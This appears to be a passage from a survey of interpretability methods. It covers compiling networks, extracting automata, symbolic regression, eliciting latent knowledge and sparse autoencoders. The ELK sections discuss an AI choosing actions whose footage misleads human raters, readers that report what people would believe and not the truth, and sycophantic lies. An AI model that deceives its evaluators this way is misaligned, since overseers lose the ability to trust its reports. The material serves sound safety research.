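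Finding the smallest sufficient set of input values remains hard even for a decision diagram, as the third row shows. But *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) shows that a simple procedure can find a sufficient set from which nothing can be removed, though it may not be the smallest. The procedure runs in polynomial time for decision diagrams and for the larger family of decomposable, deterministic circuits. It starts with all the input values and tries to drop them one at a time, putting a value back if the decision is no longer guaranteed without it.

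Suppose the unit above receives a = b = c = 1. If the procedure starts with a, it can drop it, because b = c = 1 guarantees acceptance, but it must then keep both b and c. If it starts with c, it can drop c and then b, leaving only a = 1. Both answers are correct and contain nothing superfluous, but the first is twice as long.

### Compiling binary networks

The table lists counting as hard even for a single linear unit, but it was easy in the example because of the weights. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives two bounds on the size of a decision diagram for a unit with n inputs. For arbitrary weights, the bound grows as 2^(n/2), which is 2¹²⁸ for 256 inputs. For whole-number weights, it grows only as n × W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. This is because the diagram has to track the running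 total as it tests each input, and with whole numbers only about W different totals matter. People can make any weights whole by rounding them to a fixed number of digits and scaling up, but each extra digit multiplies W by ten. When Shi and colleagues compiled a single unit that told handwritten 0s from 1s, two digits of precision were enough for 98.6% accuracy, while all ten attempts at five digits ran out of memory.

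To compile a whole network, they turned every unit into a small circuit, wired the circuits together as in the network, and compiled the result into a decomposable, deterministic form. They did this for a small network that distinguished 0s from 1s in 16 × 16-pixel black-and-white images with 98.74% accuracy. The compiled form had 5,900 nodes and reproduced the network's decisions exactly. They used it to prove that three white pixels in one image of a 0 guaranteed the answer "0", whatever the other 253 pixels were. When they filled in those other pixels to look like a 1, the network still answered "0".

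Compiled forms also revealed a difference in robustness between two networks with similar accuracy. The networks had the same design but were trained from different random starting points to tell 1s from 2s, and they scored 98.18% and 96.93%. Averaged over all possible images, it took 11.77 pixel changes to reverse a decision of one network but only 3.62 for the other. Nearly all possible images look like noise, so these averages, though exact, mostly describe inputs that nobody would ask about. On the test images, which are the kind of input the networks were meant for, the averages were closer, at 4.47 and 2.61.

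Networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 are easier to compile, because each unit only checks whether at least k of its n inputs have the required value. A decision diagram for that check needs roughly k × (n − k) nodes. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used this to compile networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, where the previous method had stopped at 64 inputs and 5 hidden units. The diagrams made it possible to count exactly how many altered inputs would fool a network, but they cover only a chosen region of inputs. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), an overview of the field, also refers to networks with hundreds of inputs. Language models are far larger, and each number in their activations can take far more than two values.

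Exact answers also depend on a compiler without bugs. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) addresses this by producing proofs, which a separate program can check, that a compiler's output is correct. So far, it does this for only one compiler, D4.

### Why compiled forms can explode

Better software will not remove the limit on size. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that if a target language can represent every formula and makes it fast to check what a formula implies, some compiled forms must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the original formula. The result assumes a widely held conjecture in complexity theory.

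Which functions these are depends on the language. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Čepek and Glišić, 2024) studies a language that stores labelled examples and gives each input the label of the closest one. For an odd number of variables, two examples (all zeros and all ones) are enough to represent "most of the inputs are 1", a function that takes exponentially many clauses to write as a list of logical conditions. Parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is odd, needs 2ⁿ stored examples, over a million for 20 variables, but its decision diagram grows only in proportion to n. With two variables, parity is the product ab from the earlier example, so a function can have a small decision diagram even when a linear probe can extract no usable information about it.

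Compiling is not always necessary either. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) considers matching constraints, under which no item may belong to more than one pair. No decomposable circuit of reasonable size can represent such a constraint, but an algorithm can quickly find the most probable set of pairs that obeys it. Someone who needs only that set can compute it directly.

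### Extracting automata

Networks that process sequences need to be compiled into a different form, because they accept inputs of any length. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates its state, a vector, after each. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but moves among a fixed list of states, some of which count as "accept". Anyone who has the automaton can quickly get exact answers to questions such as whether it ever accepts a certain pattern.

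Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by putting two kinds of query to a teacher. The first is whether a particular string is accepted, which can be answered by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, with a counterexample if it isn't, and there is no exact method for answering this. Weiss and colleagues therefore divided the network's state vectors into regions and built a second, rough automaton from them. Wherever the two automata disagreed about a string, the researchers ran the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, they returned the string to L* as a counterexample. If the rough one was wrong, they split a region and compared the automata again.

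For networks trained on random automata with 10 states and three symbols, most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, even when the network had a hidden size of 500. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols, and the procedure took at most 30 seconds. In a larger set of 54 such experiments, 36 recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. Every counterexample the method finds is real, but it can stop before finding them all, so it doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network.

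Extraction gave short, accurate descriptions of networks that had learned a simple rule, but it failed to do so for one trained to recognise simple email addresses. This network classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, yet extraction soon revealed that it also accepted "25.net". After three minutes L* produced an automaton with 134 states, which did hardly better than chance on the training strings, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned, but extraction did produce a list of strings that it misclassified.

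Recent work has widened the range of networks without removing that condition. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles very large or infinite sets of symbols and learns from recorded runs alone. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) similarly turns transformers into programs, written in a style designed to mirror a transformer's operations. It often recovered a short, readable program from small models trained on formal tasks, particularly when the model also worked on inputs longer than those in its training.

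A proof of exact agreement is possible when people design the network for extraction. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026), networks learned circuits for 14 tasks from examples. One circuit determines whether a path of at most six steps connects two points in a graph, using circuits already learned for two and four steps. Its extracted formula provably matches the intended relation on every finite graph of the permitted kind, assuming exact arithmetic. On the main tasks, 74 of 100 training attempts succeeded.

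### Fitting formulas

For networks that work with continuous quantities, the natural target is a formula. Symbolic regression searches through expressions built from operations such as addition, division and powers for a short one that fits the data well. The search becomes unmanageable when there are many variables. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) reduced it by fitting formulas to separate parts of a network. If two nested functions each have a billion candidate formulas, fitting them one after the other means searching two billion candidates instead of 10¹⁸ combinations.

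One study trained networks to predict how particles accelerate. For each pair of particles, the network computes a "message", a vector of numbers, then adds up the messages that each particle receives. Forces on a particle add up in the same way, so the messages might represent forces. The study tested this by measuring how well a linear combination of the true force components matched the largest message components, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. With messages of 100 numbers, R² was at most 0.036 in all eight simulated systems. When messages were limited to as many numbers as there were dimensions of space, it was at least 0.947. A penalty on large messages worked about as well in six systems but failed in the two with electric charges. When the messages did match forces, symbolic regression could often recover the correct force law, so converting the network into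 a formula depended on how the messages were restricted before training.

The same method produced a new formula for how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter, with an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. When Cranmer and colleagues withheld the densest fifth of the clumps from training, the network's error on them was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089. The formula's greater accuracy is useful to an astronomer, but it also means the formula can't be relied on to predict what the network will do on those clumps.

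In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) turned the approach into a general software package, which recovered the correct force law in all four particle systems they tried. They also replaced parts of one to seven layers in a language model with formulas, which made the model 2–19% faster but its predictions worse. Nearly all of the decline came from first compressing the activations into fewer dimensions. They also describe an experiment by Vafa and others in which transformers predicted planetary motion accurately, but symbolic regression on those predictions gave different force laws for different samples and never recovered Newton's law.

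### The vocabulary has to exist already

Every form in this section uses variables that someone chose beforehand. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) looks for a formula that approximates a network for classifying the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Physicists can interpret the result because they built it from quantities they had already named and knew how to calculate. The formulas that replaced parts of a language model lacked this advantage because their variables were compressed activations with no particular meaning.

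The same limit applies to the digit network. Its compiled form gives exact answers about pixels, but whether the network relies on the loop in a 0 isn't a question about particular pixels. Asking it would require defining a loop as a logical formula over all 256 pixels, then combining that formula with the compiled network, which might make the result much larger. Such a definition is at least conceivable for a loop, but nobody knows how to write one for a tampered camera, so even a perfect compilation of a network that processes the footage would leave the question about tampering unanswered.

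## Readers that agree in training and differ on harder questions

People who can't define a tampered camera can still watch footage, label the cases they are sure about, and fit a reader to those labels. But the labels constrain the reader only in cases people can judge, and many different readers give the same answers there. The answers in the cases people can't judge, which are the ones they wanted a reader for, therefore depend on which of these readers training happens to produce.

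*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), named this problem and explained it with an imaginary vault.

### The vault and its two readers

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors, traps and locks. It uses a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system tries many sequences in the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the ratings depend on the footage alone. A sequence that ends with a thief swapping the diamond for a good fake would get a high rating.

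Predicting that footage requires computing what the actions do, so the predictor's activations should contain information about the swap. Researchers could therefore train a reader on those activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would have to train it on simple cases, where people can be confident of the answer, and hope that it is also right in complicated ones.

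To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. They describe two readers that training might produce:

- The direct translator maps the predictor's variables to the person's. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, and the person has one for where the diamond is, this reader searches the points for the diamond and reports its location.
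- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor, then computes what a person who saw them would believe.

A toy example with invented numbers compares the two readers. The last two columns give each reader's answer to the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| Situation | Training cases | New cases | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
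| Diamond in place, footage shows it | 700 | 50 | yes | yes |
| Diamond stolen, footage shows the theft | 300 | 20 | no | no |
| Diamond stolen, footage shows it in place | 0 | 30 | no | yes |

Both readers score 100% on the 1,000 training cases. On the 100 new cases, the direct translator scores 100% and the human simulator 70%. Testing them on more cases like the training ones would not reveal the difference. The 70% overstates the human simulator's usefulness, because it is wrong about all 30 hidden thefts, and anyone could have answered the other 70 cases by watching the footage. If the system chooses its actions based on the human simulator's answers, it will favour plans that produce misleading footage, and hidden thefts may become more common.

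Labelling mistakes make the problem worse because they make training favour the human simulator. If ten of the 1,000 training cases were hidden thefts that the labeller missed, the human simulator would reproduce all ten mistakes and score 100%, while the direct translator would score 99%.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of both points. It defines an honest answer as the most probable one according to the AI system's own model of the world. If the evaluator who gives feedback makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible on the training objective in all situations will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that favours neither honest systems nor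 ones that give the evaluator's answers may produce either kind. This second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also applies only to methods that judge a system purely by its behaviour, so looking at how a reader computes its answers might still help.

### Better data, and why it may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy with a game. One player proposes a way to train the reader, and the other tries to describe a predictor and a person for which that method would produce a bad reader. The description must be coherent but need not be likely, and one counterexample is enough to reject the proposal.

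One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could find. The operator exploits number 9, but an onlooker thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reader that simulates this onlooker gets the case wrong and is penalized in training. A reader that simulates a more thorough onlooker, who checks all hundred weaknesses, gets it right, but would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

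AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. But in the counterexample, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The predictor could therefore use physics that people and their assistants can't learn with a similar amount of computation.

A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions, and have them adopt it. But the model that predicts best might have no variable for "diamond", and people who adopted it could then no longer label whether the diamond was there.

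### Penalties on how a reader works

If labels cannot separate the two readers, training might still favour the direct translator by penalising some feature of the human simulator. A penalty on complexity could work when the translator only has to locate a few concepts, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. It could fail with a more complex predictor, because the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor while the simulator's depends only on the person. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, a rule for counting the people in a room might be longer than a model of a person.

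A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to make its own. This could give the translator a lasting advantage if the training cases require very hard inferences. Otherwise, simulating the person takes a fixed amount of computation, and translating from a large enough predictor takes more. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly designed set of training cases could avoid this.

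They also consider penalising a reader for depending on variables that the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. The counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reader can therefore finish before the translator if it answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond is safe or people are certain to believe it is.

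Another idea is to penalize a reader for working with many predictors. This should favour the translator, which works only with the predictor it was made for, over a simulator, which needs only the footage and so works with many. But a simulator could escape the penalty by checking which predictor it has and giving nonsense answers for every predictor except the one it was made for. This check adds little complexity if that predictor is simple to describe.

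Finally, people could compare answers across many inputs. Suppose tampering occurs in two nearly identical cases but is visible in only one. If the reader reports tampering only in that case, that would suggest it is a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reader could easily learn to pass such checks, but they call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

### Two models of the world

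In announcing the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano has also put this formally. Let S be the set of histories of the world that a person can conceive of, P the probability that the person gives each one, and O(s) the observations, such as footage, that history s would produce. The AI has its own S′, P′ and O′, with observations of the same kind. Given observations ω, a person who reasons perfectly would answer a question q with

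human answer = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

where "Answer" reads the answer off the person's beliefs. The intended reader starts from the AI's beliefs and uses a map c from S′ to S:

intended answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Suppose the AI's model indicates a history in which a hacked camera shows the diamond. The map c turns this into the human history "someone hacked the camera". The human simulator in effect uses a different map, which converts the AI's history into footage and then converts the footage into what a person would conclude from it. This map turns the same history into "the diamond is there".

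Specifying the human answer requires a description of the person's model, while the intended answer requires a description of c. Christiano tentatively argues that the description of c could be longer. People may have arrived at their model by looking for a simple account of what they observe, but nothing similar keeps c short.

The simulator's answers can jump suddenly, which training might be able to penalise. If the hack leaves a visible glitch, the simulator reports a hacked camera, but if the glitch disappears, its answer jumps to "the diamond is there". The intended map makes no such jump. But penalising jumps would require a measure of how close two of the AI's histories are, and Christiano found no good way to get one without using the simulator's own map.

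Even the right c loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's doesn't, c leaves them out, and illness looks random to the person. Christiano tentatively considers this a smaller problem, because things people can't conceive of matter only if they have consequences people can conceive of.

Translation between languages poses the same difficulty. Suppose we train a language model on plenty of English and Klingon, but with no translated texts and no bilingual speakers. The model becomes fluent in both, so it probably has what it needs to translate, but it isn't clear how to train it to do so. People who don't know Klingon can't rate its translations. A debate between two models over whether "qapla" means a great success or a minor one wouldn't settle the question, because the evidence is spread thinly over many passages and the debaters could dispute the meanings of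 the other words in each one. Prompting the model with "the researchers concluded that the phrase means" produces at best a guess about what researchers would conclude, which is the answer the human simulator would give.

### Whether translation is easier to learn

None of these counterexamples shows that training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that simple training would work. The predictor already represents what is happening, so translating that into human terms may be the most natural way to answer. A small reader is also too small to contain a model of a person. This argument works well for linear probes on a network that predicts only camera footage, but it is weaker for language models. Because language models learn from text that people wrote, they may already compute what a person would believe, and a linear probe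 could pick that up as easily as the truth.

One reason to consider the worst case is that a method might work up to roughly human-level AI and then fail with little warning, leaving people no time to develop another. A method that worked for every predictor would remove that risk. Another reason is that simple imagined cases are quicker to study than real networks. Christiano put the chance that a method exists that works for every predictor at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

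### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels are what makes the human simulator attractive, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes yes-or-no questions without answers and completes each one twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No". It records the activations for both versions and subtracts the average of each group, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then fits a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising the average of

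(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine whether a high or low probability means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored whichever choice was more accurate.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on that model stayed about the same, at 82.1% without those questions and 83.8% with them.

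A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth, can bring the loss to zero. If the property is written h = 1 or h = 0, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. This doesn't prove that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it, so they also ran experiments. They gave film reviews to the language model Chinchilla, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods dropped to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, on whether a review was positive, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly.

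A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. When the prompt only described her general attitude, almost half of the CCS probes still gave her answers on the topic that attitude concerned. A person's opinions are as consistent under negation as the truth is, so this consistency can't rule out a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

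### Models that err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built cases in which a probe could learn either the truth or something that usually matches it. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic error when it named Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the correct answer, and tested them on Bob's, where the two can differ.

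Probes on the middle layers mostly reported the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe that tracks Bob's errors and one that tracks the truth. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead, which was hard to predict from their scores on Alice's prompts. The researchers therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as at the best layer.

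CCS recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test when fitted on Alice's easy questions. It recovered 15% when fitted without labels on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, which is closer to its intended use.

These results support the optimistic view for models that already had most of the relevant knowledge before light further training taught them to make mistakes. Training that adjusted all the weights lowered the best method's figure in the harder test from 76% to 69% on the models compared. Bob's errors follow simple rules, so the experiment gives little evidence about a network that has learned in detail what people believe.

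### From easy questions to hard ones

*Eliciting latent knowledge* depends on generalization from easy questions to hard ones, which researchers have since measured on ordinary tasks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions, with material ranging from third-grade science to university-level problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) had less encouraging results. It ranked questions in six datasets by how thousands of models had answered them, and found that neither easy nor hard training data brought consistent gains across the whole range. The ranking deliberately ignores what people find difficult, which is the kind of difficulty that limits human labels. Neither result is much evidence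 about the human simulator, because experts know the answers to questions like these, and a reader that simulated an expert would score as well as one that reported the truth.

For truth probes, hard questions are those that require the model to keep track of intermediate results, according to Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect whether statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" were true. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The answer was therefore linearly readable, but the easier statements had led to the wrong direction. (The harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the drop.)

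In some early layers, probes trained on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar sentences but got nearly every comparison backwards when the sentences contained "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes had mostly learned a combination of a sentence's truth and whether it was negated. Among affirmative sentences, that combination is indistinguishable from truth.

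*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to the vault by including sycophantic lies, in which a model goes along with the user. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five other types of truth but failed to detect these lies. Transfer between sycophantic lies and the other types was better in models before the training that turns them into chat assistants. That training seems to have moved sycophancy away from the directions that other truth probes use.

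In one case, a method clearly did better than copying people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a task at which pretrained models far outperform humans. Five annotators were right 60% of the time, and prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability. When the model generated its own labels, accuracy reached 80%, as high as with correct labels. The method works only if the wanted concept is already prominent in the model. For example, when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method could not recover that definition.

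In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how often such conditions matter for unsupervised methods and for probes trained on easy questions, using data closer to what an overseer would have. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as about maths.

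Training data with few bad examples also caused problems. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, no method that used the set had an AUROC above 0.75 at telling malicious commands from safe ones. A probe trained only on simple comparisons of numbers, which does not use that set, reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 with the 8B model. Combining several probes, or mixing the two approaches, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct answers.

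A probe that scores well on more data of the same kind may still fail on harder questions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if the true answer and the answer the model's instructions call for always match in training, we can't tell which one a probe has learned. Finding out requires test cases in which the two differ. For the vault, that would mean staging thefts that the footage doesn't show, but we can only stage thefts that use tricks someone has thought of.

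*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) changes the model's training instead of the reader's. During training, the model receives feedback from evaluators of varying quality and is told how good each one is. After training, people ask it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator took part in training, so the answers depend on whether the model extrapolates towards the truth or towards what a better-informed version of the people who trained it would say.

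## Re-expressing activations as sparse, labelled features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Unlike a probe, it can be trained without a question or labelled examples, and people work out afterwards what each direction stands for. One dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-9B has about 131,000 directions, called features, and feature 122,774 responds to mentions of living rooms. To check whether a text mentions a living room, people can look at how strongly that feature activates.

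The conversion t is then a change of coordinates, and a reader only has to compare one number with a threshold. The effort is in learning and labelling the dictionary, which is done once for each layer of interest and can be reused for any number of queries.

### More concepts than dimensions

Re-expressing activations is necessary because a network does not give every concept its own place in them. An activation has at most thousands of numbers, and a language model probably represents many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit them in by using directions that are not quite at right angles, so the concepts overlap a little.

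Suppose an activation has two numbers and the network has to represent three concepts, with these directions:

- bread = (1, 0)
- chess = (−0.5, 0.87)
- rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about bread gives h = (1, 0). The weighted sum w·h is 1 for bread and −0.5 for each of the others, so setting negative results to zero recovers the right answer, (1, 0, 0). A text about bread and chess gives h = (0.5, 0.87). The three sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identify the right concepts, but at half strength. If a text is about all three, the directions cancel to give h = (0, 0), and nothing can be recovered. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that overlap much less than these.

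The example also shows why the original numbers are hard to read one at a time. The first number in h is −0.5 for both chess and rain, so you can't distinguish them by that number alone.

### Learning the dictionary and labelling it

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z, the sparse code:

z = σ(h W_enc + b_enc)

Here W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and offsets, and σ sets small values to zero. In the version called JumpReLU, each entry has its own learned threshold, and any value below it becomes 0 while the rest stay as they are. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

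ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec

Each row of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and z gives the amount of each direction to add. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The sparsity term makes training favour the concept directions, even though nobody has specified the concepts. In the example, a dictionary with the three concept directions rebuilds every text about a single topic perfectly with one entry, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary with four entries pointing right, left, up and down also rebuilds these texts perfectly, but it needs two entries for chess (some "left" and some "up") and two for rain, so its average penalty over the three topics is 5λ/3.

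The features are numbered directions that initially have no names. Researchers label a feature by collecting the passages in which its value is highest and asking a language model to describe what the passages have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, offers such labels for many SAEs.

The method became popular after Anthropic (2023) applied it to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its researchers rated how interpretable the model's neurons (the hidden units inside a layer) and features were on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Anthropic hoped that features would eventually let people monitor and steer models from the inside, and thought the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". During 2024, researchers trained SAEs on much larger models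 and showed that fixing a feature at a high value could change what a model wrote. Researchers also hoped that a probe built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data than one that uses every number in the activation.

### Tests against simpler readers

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested that hope on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text, passed it through an SAE, and kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They fitted a probe to those features alone and compared it with five standard kinds of classifier fitted to the original activation.

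For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, then checked whether including SAE probes among the candidates improved the score on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Including SAE probes also didn't meaningfully improve the average score when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When the researchers flipped some training labels at random, a plain linear probe did at least as well as an SAE probe.

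They also used eight tasks in which the test data differed systematically from the training data, and here the SAE probes often did worse than a linear probe. One cause was the living-room feature, which by itself had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French. When they tried "living room" in 15 other languages, the feature responded more weakly to all of them than to the English. It did not respond to the French at all, so someone who trusted its label would wrongly conclude that the French phrase did not refer to a living room.

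Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect the comparison favoured the SAE probes. On 60 of their datasets, they let the SAE probe use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the ordinary probes saw only the last token. The SAE probe won 19.6% of the time. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the SAE probe won only 8.7% of the time.

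Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, and the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely into interpretable parts. One reason Lindsey (2026) gives in *Interpretability team priorities update* is that safety work already needs interpretability, for instance to catch misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

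*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts. The concepts came from the published labels of the SAE features under test, so each supposedly had its own feature. The methods were tested on detecting whether a text contained a concept and on steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include the concept. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2, giving low marks to those that stopped being fluent or ignored the user's request.

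| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words, no activations | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

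The figures are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models. Counting words was enough for an AUROC of 0.914, so the detection task mostly required recognising vocabulary. The high scores near the top of the table are therefore less impressive than they look, and the SAE feature's 0.695 looks worse because the task needed little understanding.

### Why the features fall short

The sparse code omits some of what an activation contains. The dictionary may lack a direction for the concept someone is looking for, and anyone who reads only the features misses whatever the decoder fails to rebuild. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions usually made the model's next-token predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That was a rough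 extrapolation, and SAEs have improved since. However, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study of 113 tasks, warns that better reconstruction may not mean better results on tasks people care about. Among eight SAE designs published in 2023 and 2024, newer ones made only slightly better probes, and the trend was not statistically significant.

The sparsity term causes a different problem. Suppose a model has one direction a for "animal" and another d for "dog". The activation for a text about a dog contains both, so h = a + d. A dictionary with separate entries for a and d must use both, which incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the "dog" entry points along a + d instead, it reconstructs the activation just as well with a penalty of only λ. Training therefore favours a "dog" feature that includes "animal", together with an "animal" feature that stays at zero whenever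 the animal is a dog. Researchers call this feature absorption. Looking up "animal" then works for most animals but fails for every dog, and the label doesn't indicate this exception. A concept can also split into several narrower features, each covering some of the cases.

This may partly explain why SAEs with more active features per token made better probes in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, although a longer code also preserves more of the activation. This puts the method's two aims in conflict, because a shorter code is easier for a person to read.

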